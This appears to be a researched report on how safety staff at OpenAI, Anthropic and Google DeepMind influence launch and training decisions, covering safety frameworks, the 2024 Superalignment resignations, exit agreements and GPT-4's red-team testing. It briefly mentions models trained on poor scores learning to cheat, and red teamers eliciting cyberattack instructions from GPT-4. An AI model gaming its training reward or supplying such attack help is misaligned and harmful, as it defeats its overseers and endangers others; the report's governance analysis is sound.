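# How safety researchers inside frontier AI companies influence decisions without formal authority

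## Who decides at a frontier AI company, and how staff without authority can affect the decision

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the risks of their own models. Safety researchers are the members of this staff who do research, and few of them have formal authority, meaning a written right to approve, block or delay a decision. A safety researcher may know more than anyone else at the company about how a new model could help criminals, but have no vote on whether to release it.

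People without a vote can still influence a decision, usually called informal influence. Between 2022 and 2026, safety staff at the three companies objected to launches, training plans and an executive's political donations, and in some cases the company then changed course. It is harder to tell whether the objection caused the change, because that requires knowing what the company was deciding, who made the final decision, and what the objector could do.

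### Launches, training runs and conduct

Launch decisions cover when a model is released, to whom, and with which safeguards. They have a date, a meeting and usually a document, so they are the easiest to study. But companies often use a model internally before any customer sees it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* and argue that hardly anyone governs it. A review that considers only outside customers comes too late to affect what the model has already done inside the company.

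Training decisions cover what a model learns from, what it is rewarded for, and whether a training run starts, continues or stops. Much of the recent argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards behaviour that scores higher. A model trained on a badly chosen score can learn to cheat, and by launch week the habit is hard to remove. A researcher who wants to change how a model behaves therefore has to win the argument months before the launch meeting.

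It is harder to say who decides matters of conduct. Every company has norms about whether researchers may publish results that make a product look bad, whether a manager can skip a test when the deadline is close, how executives spend their political money, and what happens to people who complain. Nobody puts these questions on the agenda of a launch review, and often nobody decides them. A practice continues until someone objects, and everyone else learns the rule from how managers treat that person.

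### Who has the final word

Each of the three companies has a safety framework, a published policy that sets the safeguards a model must have based on what it can do. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about who decides. Staff first run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders from different departments. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold, or asks for a deeper study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the remaining risk. The panel can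 then recommend launch, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or recommend stronger ones.

The panel only advises on launches. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate, who makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the panel's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also act without hearing from the panel, which, in OpenAI's wording, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The panel does have the authority to approve the threat models, which are the company's written accounts of how a model could lead to mass harm, and to decide whether a borderline model falls under the framework.

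The board sits above the chief executive, and its role has grown. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared an early set of three company policies and found only intentions to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI (2024) then created a Safety and Security Committee of the board to make recommendations to the other directors. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its first members. After a 90-day review, OpenAI adopted the committee's proposals in five areas, starting with independent governance for safety, and Altman left the committee. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversaw major model releases. Under the April 2025 framework, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, places the committee on the board of the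 OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and gives the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversight for European Union purposes.

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides on launches, the board can overrule that decision, and everyone else advises. That includes the Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as a planned advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners.

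Accounts differ on who applies the framework from day to day. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and added OpenAI's denial a day later. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, senior people are each responsible for one subject, so a junior researcher whose concern spans two subjects may find that nobody below Jain is clearly responsible for it.

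The formal rules changed most for training in 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had dealt mainly with deployment, and it required full safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and described a rule that gives ordinary staff something close to formal authority. When automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

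OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then read the case, and each of them can veto the run.

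If OpenAI follows its guidelines, its head of safety will be able to veto training, a power that nobody below the chief executive has over a launch. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected them to change. It is also unclear whether a veto would stop a chief executive who was determined to go ahead.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They generally could not tell who held the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored highest, at 75%, on having a dedicated executive risk officer, which it calls the Responsible Scaling Officer. The median company scored zero. Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's policy, this officer and the chief executive together made the final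 judgement on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied on councils rather than a named officer, so an outsider would struggle to identify which individual could block a release. A model that had reached one of the framework's dangerous capability levels could go on general release only after an appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The possible bodies included councils at Google DeepMind and one at Google, its parent company.

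All of this describes what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues graded those documents and acknowledged that practice may differ. Outside checks do not show whether it does. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that outside assurance mostly consisted of security certificates and tests of particular models, with little evidence that it covered governance or whether a company keeps to its own framework. If a chief executive overrode an advisory panel in 2025, the public would probably have learned of it only from someone who was present.

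### How someone without a vote moves a launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday, and nine people meet on Monday to confirm the date. One of them, Ines, is a researcher who tests models for hacking ability. Over the weekend, she got the model to write a working attack in one of twelve tries with the planned safeguards switched on. She thinks the company should delay the release.

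Her most direct way to influence the decision is to present the evidence. The other eight people don't know about the one-in-twelve figure until she tells them, and most executives would rather hear it on Monday than read it in a newspaper a month later. OpenAI's process allows for this, since the Capabilities Report includes any observation that should change how the panel interprets the scores. But if someone at the table accepts the number and still considers the risk tolerable, presenting the evidence won't help her further.

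Much of her influence came earlier, when she wrote the test. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance, a score at which a model may have reached a dangerous level. Whoever proposes that score and picks the tasks influences the decision before the meeting takes place. Ines can also influence it by drafting the hacking page of the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests. The executives can edit her page, but they have to consider how the one-in-twelve figure would look to outsiders alongside the decision to launch.

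Ines could also bring a fix. Suppose she has spent the past month building a filter that stops nearly all of these attacks and barely slows the model. The company could then launch on Thursday with the filter on, without an open-ended delay. The amount of computing a safeguard uses matters a great deal. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it watched, and an engineer who halved that figure might do more to get monitoring adopted than any number of memos. The Safety Advisory Group also tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which favors safeguards that use little computing. But Ines would have helped the launch happen on time, so she would have made things worse if the filter let attacks through.

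Or she might phone the chief scientist, who trusts her, on Sunday night. The chief scientist might then propose a week's delay on Monday, and the meeting might agree.

 is how such a call tends to begin, and nobody takes minutes of it. The record of Monday's meeting will show the chief scientist's view and leave Ines out. Private persuasion probably accounts for a large share of real influence. It also depends on one relationship, and it ends when that colleague leaves.

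If the call fails, she can object in front of everyone. An executive can ignore a private message without consequences, but eight colleagues will have heard this objection. Those who shared her doubt learn they are not alone, and whoever overrides her knows there will be witnesses if the launch goes badly. OpenAI's framework gives people in her position some support through two rights, though neither can stop a launch. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Any employee may also report a suspected breach of the framework, which the company has committed to track and investigate.

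Threatening to leave gives managers more to lose. It works best if Ines is hard to replace, could easily get another job, and might take colleagues with her. If she threatens to leave and then stays, managers are unlikely to believe a second threat. They may also reasonably doubt the first, because staff at these companies often receive valuable shares over several years.

A researcher's last route is to go public, through a journalist, a regulator or a post under her own name. She gives up most of her standing inside the company, and perhaps her job, to bring pressure from people the company cannot control. The law has made this route somewhat stronger. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A leaked memo about a skipped test, which might once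 have only embarrassed the company, could now also be evidence of a violation.

### Hirschman's exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation who think it is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Voice carries more weight when managers believe the speaker could leave, even if nobody has resigned yet. For example, Ines's complaint on Monday carries more weight if everyone knows that a rival has offered her a job.

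Hirschman also warned that where leaving is easy, people may not bother to argue, and that those who care most about quality tend to leave first, taking the best arguments with them. Someone who resigns can no longer threaten to leave. They may get brief public attention, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI in May 2024, but they will not be at the next launch meeting. The threat also works only if managers want the person to stay, and a chief executive who finds the safety team a nuisance may welcome a resignation.

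He also described what happens to dissenters who stay, drawing on accounts of American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. They came to be treated as official doubters by their colleagues, who listened to them but knew beforehand what they would say, and the policy continued. OpenAI's dissent report could likewise become a required objection that everybody expects and discounts. The training team's duty to respond offers some protection against this, as does having people with a veto among the readers.

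### Telling influence from coincidence

In Ines's case, the launch could slip from Thursday to the following Tuesday. She might believe she caused the delay, while the head of product might remember a shortage of computing capacity. Both could be right, and four questions help to assess a claim like hers.

A safety researcher's objection can influence a launch decision only if she raises it before the decision is made, though a later warning may influence the next launch. Published accounts are often vague about dates, and a memo with a timestamp is better evidence of when she objected than a recollection.

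Judging whether a decision changed requires some idea of what the company would otherwise have done. A five-day delay is a small change, and it may not have made anyone safer if the model was released with the same safeguards. A company can also adopt a new policy in response to criticism without changing the disputed decision.

Ines has a reason to overstate her part in the delay, and the company has a reason to present it as its own prudence. Testimony is more credible when it goes against the interests of the person giving it, as when an executive concedes that a researcher was right or a departed critic admits that the company listened.

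When a company makes the decision its staff wanted, there are usually several other possible explanations, such as a technical fault, a competitor's launch date, a new law, a security incident, or a chief executive who had already made up their mind. OpenAI attributed its 2026 pause to a security incident and preliminary evidence that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking. Staff concern may also have mattered, but the pause alone is not enough to show that it did. The evidence for staff influence is strongest when the other possible causes would have led to a different decision, for example when commercial pressure favoured launching and the company waited.

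Even with these questions, the available evidence is skewed towards failures. When Ines's Sunday phone call works, nobody outside the company hears of it, because the details are confidential, the chief scientist has no reason to reveal having been persuaded, and Ines wants the next call to work too. When the call fails and she resigns, she may give interviews. The public therefore learns of failures mostly from people who left, who know a great deal and are also understandably angry. Until May 2024, OpenAI discouraged even these people from speaking by using financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

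Companies also bias the record, because they announce improvements but seldom mention who had to fight for them. There is very little evidence about what happens between announcements. Stix and colleagues acknowledged a significant gap in information about how companies use their models internally, and found no public evidence either way on whether companies seriously scrutinize the models before that use.

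Safety staff probably have more influence than they appear to over small matters, such as where to set a test threshold or whether to add a filter, because their successes are hidden. This is less clear for large decisions, since a cancelled launch or a halted training run is difficult to hide from hundreds of colleagues, and staff who stay have their own reason to believe that staying was worthwhile. A well-documented failure is good evidence about one decision at one company, but a shortage of documented successes is much weaker evidence that staff lack influence, especially over small decisions or when they influence them privately.

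## The departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, and the company closed the team. One of them, Jan Leike, publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. OpenAI thanked him and did not bring the team back. In the same weeks another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, helped expose a contract term that kept people quiet after they left, and OpenAI dropped the term within days. The two outcomes are unusually easy to compare because the same executives faced both objections at almost the same time.

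### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. The team gave itself four years to work out how to make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, follow human intentions, a problem researchers call alignment. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who was already head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, test whether it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge scale to work on aligning superintelligence.

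That plan needed a great deal of computing power, or compute. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over the next four years. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The promise was vague about both how much compute OpenAI would provide and when. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. On the most literal reading, it had to provide 20 units, regardless of how much compute it acquired later. If its total then grew to 1,000 units, those 20 units would be 2% of the total. OpenAI could meet the promise by providing five units a year for four years, or by providing one unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth.

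Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never learned which schedule the company had in mind. One source said there were no clear metrics for calculating the 20%. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to that amount. Its compute came out of the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as flex compute, but the sources said executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

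The refusals very likely happened. The sources were anonymous, and people who lose an argument over resources tend to remember it as unfair, but these sources described a specific budget process and named the executives involved, and Leike complained about compute under his own name. The refusals may not have broken the promise, because OpenAI had until July 2027, on the most generous reading, to provide most of the compute. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that in the team's first ten months, the people with formal authority over compute usually refused its requests for more.

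That summer, a group of senators wrote to OpenAI asking whether it planned to honour its compute commitment (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). NDTV reported that the company said it was still upholding the commitment. OpenAI also said that it had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the whole company, which Altman repeated in a post on 1 August 2024.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, since the company called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI committed the compute to aligning superintelligence, and described this as additional to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. If it now counts that product work towards the 20%, it has changed what it promised. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without a breakdown of its compute.

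### The board crisis of November 2023

Four months after the announcement, Sutskever, the team's more senior leader, took part in an attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. The board had the authority to do this. Sutskever, who was a member, voted for the dismissal, and Kahn reported that the board chose him to give Altman the news.

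More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, days after voting to remove Altman (CNN, 2024). Altman was back within five days. Three board members concerned about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most economically valuable work, lost their seats (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

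OpenAI's employees had no vote on the board's decision, but they overturned it by threatening to leave. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. It was also conditional, so the board could still keep the staff by giving in. Nearly everyone joined the threat at once, so the board risked being left in charge of a company with almost no staff. Many signatories also had a financial reason to sign, because OpenAI was about to let employees sell some of their shares, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

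None of this made the company more cautious. In November 2023 most of the staff wanted Altman back as chief executive, and they used their leverage to support him against the directors who worried most about safety. Giving employees more influence would not necessarily make a frontier AI company safer, because the effect depends on what most of them want.

### The team without Sutskever

Sutskever kept his title for six more months but never returned to work. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. They also said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Leike, a respected researcher but not a founder, now had to make that case alone.

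Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the crisis, while one said that the shortage had been there from the start. Both accounts can be partly true, but they suggest different causes. If the shortage worsened in November, the team had been relying on Sutskever and suffered when he fell out with the chief executive. If it was just as bad in September, Sutskever's standing had done little for the team even before he lost it, and it is more likely that OpenAI never had enough chips and always put products first. The majority account fits better with Leike's, which dated the worst of the trouble to "the past few months". These are all recollections, though, and nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question without the quarterly budgets.

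In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a stand-in for the future problem of humans supervising superintelligence. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kokotajlo, who shared these concerns and worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022, told Goldman that the removal of the three directors "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He thought that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had been consolidating power ever since, and that people focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginal. He admitted that he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes. His account is still useful as a description of how the company felt to someone on the losing side, because that feeling leads people to stop arguing and leave.

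### Leike's complaints and the company's reply

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after the launch of GPT-4o, and Leike resigned within about a day. In a post quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Unlike Leike, he made no public complaint, so his exit is poor evidence of a protest over safety.

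Leike protested in a series of posts that Friday. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, working on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, robustness to attack, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. He was worried that OpenAI was not on course to get these right. He said his team had sometimes struggled for compute over the past few months, and that over "the past years" safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

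Leike did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% promise, though he was the person best placed to do so. He also did not name a launch that the company should have delayed or an executive who had blocked him. OpenAI could therefore agree with much of what he wrote without changing any particular decision. He made one direct request, asking the remaining employees to bring about the cultural change themselves.

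OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, an essay for the website Lawfare, the law professor Salib (2024) interpreted this as an almost immediate response to the resignations. But a company spokesperson told CNN that OpenAI had begun to dissolve the team some weeks before. If so, Leike's resignation did not cause the closure, and the coming closure may have been part of the reason he left. OpenAI had a motive for saying this, since a planned reorganisation looks better than a collapse. But large teams are seldom dissolved in three days, so the company's account is at least plausible.

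Closing the team may have helped safety in some ways. The spokesperson argued that spreading the researchers across other groups would help OpenAI reach the same goals. Holmes took this possibility seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A researcher who sits with the people building a model hears about problems earlier than one in a separate team, and can fix some of them without asking permission. But nobody then argues for the long-term work as a whole when the quarterly compute budget is set, which was a serious drawback for a programme whose main difficulty was getting compute.

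Altman first replied briefly, agreeing with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it. He and Brockman posted a longer statement the next day, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduced in full. They said that OpenAI had raised awareness of AI's risks, built the foundations for releasing models safely, and adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. They promised rigorous testing, "world-class security", and safety research on different timescales. They said they did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety bar for release, and that it would be acceptable if this delayed releases.

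That last sentence came closest to a concession, but it did not commit the company to anything. The two men did not mention compute, the 20%, or the team they had just closed. Kahn took the statement to mean that they preferred testing the models under development to theoretical work on making later ones safe. People can reasonably hold either view of research strategy, so OpenAI's leaders could give this answer to Leike in public without embarrassment.

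Journalists disagreed about what the resignations meant for the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) said they might signal a wider split inside OpenAI, but were at least as likely to be the "last gasp of dissent" over the company's speed.

### How many people left

Others left both before and after Leike. Fortune (2024) listed three earlier departures that year: Kokotajlo, William Saunders, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. By 21 May, Kahn had counted at least six safety researchers from various teams who had left in recent months, in addition to Superalignment's two leaders.

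The best-known figure came from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. Kokotajlo had left in April and was by then a public critic, so his number deserves checking, but it fits the named departures fairly well. Goldman named eight people who had left since the spring, including John Schulman, another cofounder. Adding Sutskever, Leike, the three on Fortune's list, and Cullen O'Keefe, whom Salib mentioned, brings the total to 14, exactly the number of departures Kokotajlo's figures imply. The match is partly luck, since nobody has published a list of the 30 and some of these people may not have been on it, but the scale of the loss seems right.

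The reasons for the departures are much less certain. Kokotajlo suspected that many of the others shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and unready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. He said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and described people "individually giving up". Some presumably left for better jobs or more interesting work, as is common in the industry. The number also excluded safety staff who worked on the risks of OpenAI's current products. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

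Obsolete, a newsletter on the politics of AI, traced further changes among senior staff up to April 2025. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his job as head of preparedness in July 2024. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October, and OpenAI dissolved his team too. Lilian Weng, who led work on safety systems, left in November. Mądry, Weng and Schulman had all been among the five staff members on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created less than two weeks after Leike's posts. Within a year, none of the three still held the role that had put them on the committee. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that the company had broken it up and transferred its seven employees.

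The committee is the change most likely to have resulted from Leike's resignation. The timing fits, and OpenAI was under pressure to show that someone was in charge of safety. But the committee gave the researchers no compute. At most, his resignation led the company to adopt a new procedure, but not to reverse the decision he had objected to.

### The exit agreements

Kokotajlo had resigned in April and, like everyone who left OpenAI, received documents to sign. These barred former employees from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many people were probably worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May, the same day as Leike's posts.

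Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. He seems to have been the first to refuse, though the agreement would have made any earlier refusals hard to hear about. He accepted that he might lose his shares in return for being free to talk. Everyone who had signed before him was unable to say why they had left or to tell the next person leaving what they would face. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI let people exit but took away the voice that usually comes with it.

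The day after Piper's article, Altman posted that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was already correcting the paperwork. Within about a week, the company was writing to former employees to say that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard documents and released people from the clauses they had already signed, except where the promise was mutual.

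OpenAI gave up the clause within days of the public learning about it, and exposure is by far the best explanation for the timing. The company said that it had noticed the problem in February and begun to update its documents in April, but Piper then obtained exit papers dated as late as 29 April that still contained the threat and were signed by the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. She also found Altman's signature on corporate documents that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back, though he may not have read them closely. Even so, two months is a long time to keep using a clause that the company regarded as a mistake.

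The victory was only partial. Because OpenAI is a private company, its employees could usually sell their shares only in sales that it organised. It had also used the possibility of excluding people from these sales to pressure them, and its first letters to former staff did not clearly give this up. Anyone still holding shares therefore had some reason to avoid criticising the company.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert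 body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request. The last request went furthest, since it would have let employees judge for themselves when internal channels had failed. OpenAI later took some steps in the same direction, such as including a route for reporting suspected breaches in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, but an internal route falls well short of an independent body. There is also little evidence that the company added it because of the letter.

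### Why one objection worked

The simplest difference is how much OpenAI had to give up. A company loses almost nothing by removing a contract clause, particularly one it has never enforced. Compute, however, was OpenAI's scarcest resource, and chips that went to Leike's team could not train or run a product. An executive could believe that the team's work was valuable and still turn down its request because many other teams had asked for the same chips.

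Proof also mattered. Piper could publish the exit agreement, so readers could see its terms and who had signed it. Leike had no equivalent evidence. The 20% compute promise had no schedule and no agreed measure, so OpenAI could say it was keeping its word and nobody could show otherwise. A safety team that obtains a public promise from its company would do well to ask for a quarterly figure at the same time, while the company still wants the good publicity.

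The exit agreement also affected far more people than the refusal of compute, which hurt a team of about 25. It threatened the savings of everyone who worked at OpenAI, including engineers with no interest in superintelligence. Employees had revolted to restore Altman six months earlier, so he had good reason to reassure them about their shares. The agreement was also harder to defend. Many serious people thought that OpenAI should put its chips into products or into testing current models, but hardly anyone was willing to argue in public that a former employee should lose millions of dollars for criticising the company.

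Legal risk may also help explain why OpenAI retreated so fast. A court might not have enforced a lifelong ban on criticism backed by a threat to property that people had already earned, and OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew this. But the legal position was the same in April, when OpenAI was still sending the documents out, so legal risk can't explain the change without the publicity.

This comparison makes the successful objection look a little more impressive than it was. Dropping the clause changed what former employees could say, which matters for later disputes, but it made no model safer and was a much smaller concession than a fifth of the company's compute. If Kokotajlo had refused to sign unless OpenAI restored the Superalignment team's budget, he would very probably have got nothing.

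### Whether leaving spent influence or created it

Salib argued that the departures were themselves a sign of danger. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for someone who believed that AI could be catastrophic, because it had the best models to study, immense resources, and a good position from which to warn the public. In his view, people who gave that up must have concluded that the company had abandoned its commitment to safety. He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete, because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable.

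Salib's argument has some merit, because people who resign give something up, which makes them more believable than people who only complain. But he overestimated how much Leike gave up, since Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of the month and could continue similar research there. Sutskever had voted to remove his own chief executive, who was then reinstated, and that would make most people's jobs untenable whatever the company thought about safety. The departures are good evidence that several well-informed people had lost faith in OpenAI's leadership, but weaker evidence about how dangerous its models were.

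Leike had little influence left inside the company. Executives were already refusing his requests, his co-leader had been absent for six months, and OpenAI was probably already breaking up his team. Staying might have let him protect a few projects. His public resignation drew a reply from Altman and Brockman, and reporters started asking about the 20%. The senators asked about compute two months later, and it is hard to imagine them doing so if the team's leaders had quietly stayed.

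Other politicians took up the former employees' concerns that August. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about the company's non-disclosure agreements, citing the "Right to Warn" letter. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked how OpenAI protected whistleblowers, as The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) reported. Kokotajlo and Saunders also wrote in support of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that OpenAI opposed, but the governor vetoed it in September. Leaving gave the former employees an audience they could not have had while at OpenAI, though in 2024 that audience mostly responded by writing letters.

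Kokotajlo clearly gained more influence than he gave up by leaving OpenAI. He had been one governance researcher among many, and he became known for turning down the money. His influence came more from refusing to sign the exit agreement than from resigning, since many people had resigned from OpenAI before him and the public heard nothing from them. He told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference while at OpenAI, but that he regretted not leaving sooner.

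The other departures are harder to defend as a strategy, and most of these people probably didn't intend them as one. Each individual departure made the remaining group smaller and its arguments easier to ignore. OpenAI could withstand the losses. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in June 2024 that most employees seemed content and that jobs at the company were still highly sought after. The team might have done better if all 25 members had threatened to resign together over compute in January 2024, while the company still wanted to keep them. They had rare skills, and rival companies would have hired them. But they would have had less leverage than the 700 employees who threatened to resign in November 2023, and after that the leadership knew that most of the staff were on its side.

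The end of the non-disparagement clause made later resignations more informative. When Brundage left that October, he wrote publicly that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that limits on what he could publish were one of his reasons for leaving. He might have spoken out under the old terms too, as Kokotajlo had, but he no longer had to risk his shares to do it.

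## Launch decisions at OpenAI from GPT-4 to 2026

The Superalignment team lost an argument about compute that OpenAI settled in private budget meetings. The company's launches are better documented. Between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI tested one model for about seven months before releasing it and ran another's most important safety tests in a week. It also withdrew an update four days after starting to release it, and shelved a feature that Altman had already announced.

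### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI was working with GPT-4 by early August 2022 but did not release it until 14 March 2023. OpenAI described its work between those dates in the model's system card, appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Experts inside and outside the company manually tried to get harmful answers from the model, and staff ran tests to measure how often it gave them. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse certain requests and added protections such as monitoring. In the card, OpenAI wrote that this work had reduced the risks but not completely eliminated them.

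The months of testing seem to have made GPT-4 safer. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed some of the red teamers, the outside experts whom OpenAI had asked to attack the model. One of them, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, had explored how GPT-4 might help with a cyberattack on military systems and got more detailed instructions than she expected. She and other security testers found that the answers became considerably safer over the testing period. This kind of improvement takes months because a tester has to find a dangerous answer, wait for OpenAI to train against it, and try again.

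The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", the Federation of American Scientists reported. Another red teamer, Aviv Ovadya, concluded that red teaming alone was not enough. OpenAI largely agreed and described its own protections as limited and, in some cases, brittle.

It is less clear that safety staff caused the wait, because OpenAI has not said who asked for it or whether anyone resisted. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by waiting. No rival had released a comparable model, and from November 2022 OpenAI had a hugely popular product in ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. The product team presumably wanted some of those months too, since training a model to refuse harmful requests happens alongside training it to be useful.

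OpenAI's leaders could have ended the wait at any time, since the Preparedness Framework did not exist yet. The company had asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between AI developers, and the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. OpenAI launched in March anyway and did not explain in the system card why it had rejected the longer wait.

### Microsoft's test in India

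Microsoft may already have made GPT-4 available to the public while OpenAI was still testing it. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to prevent this. According to Microsoft, they set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that crossed one needed a review before its first release. They used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

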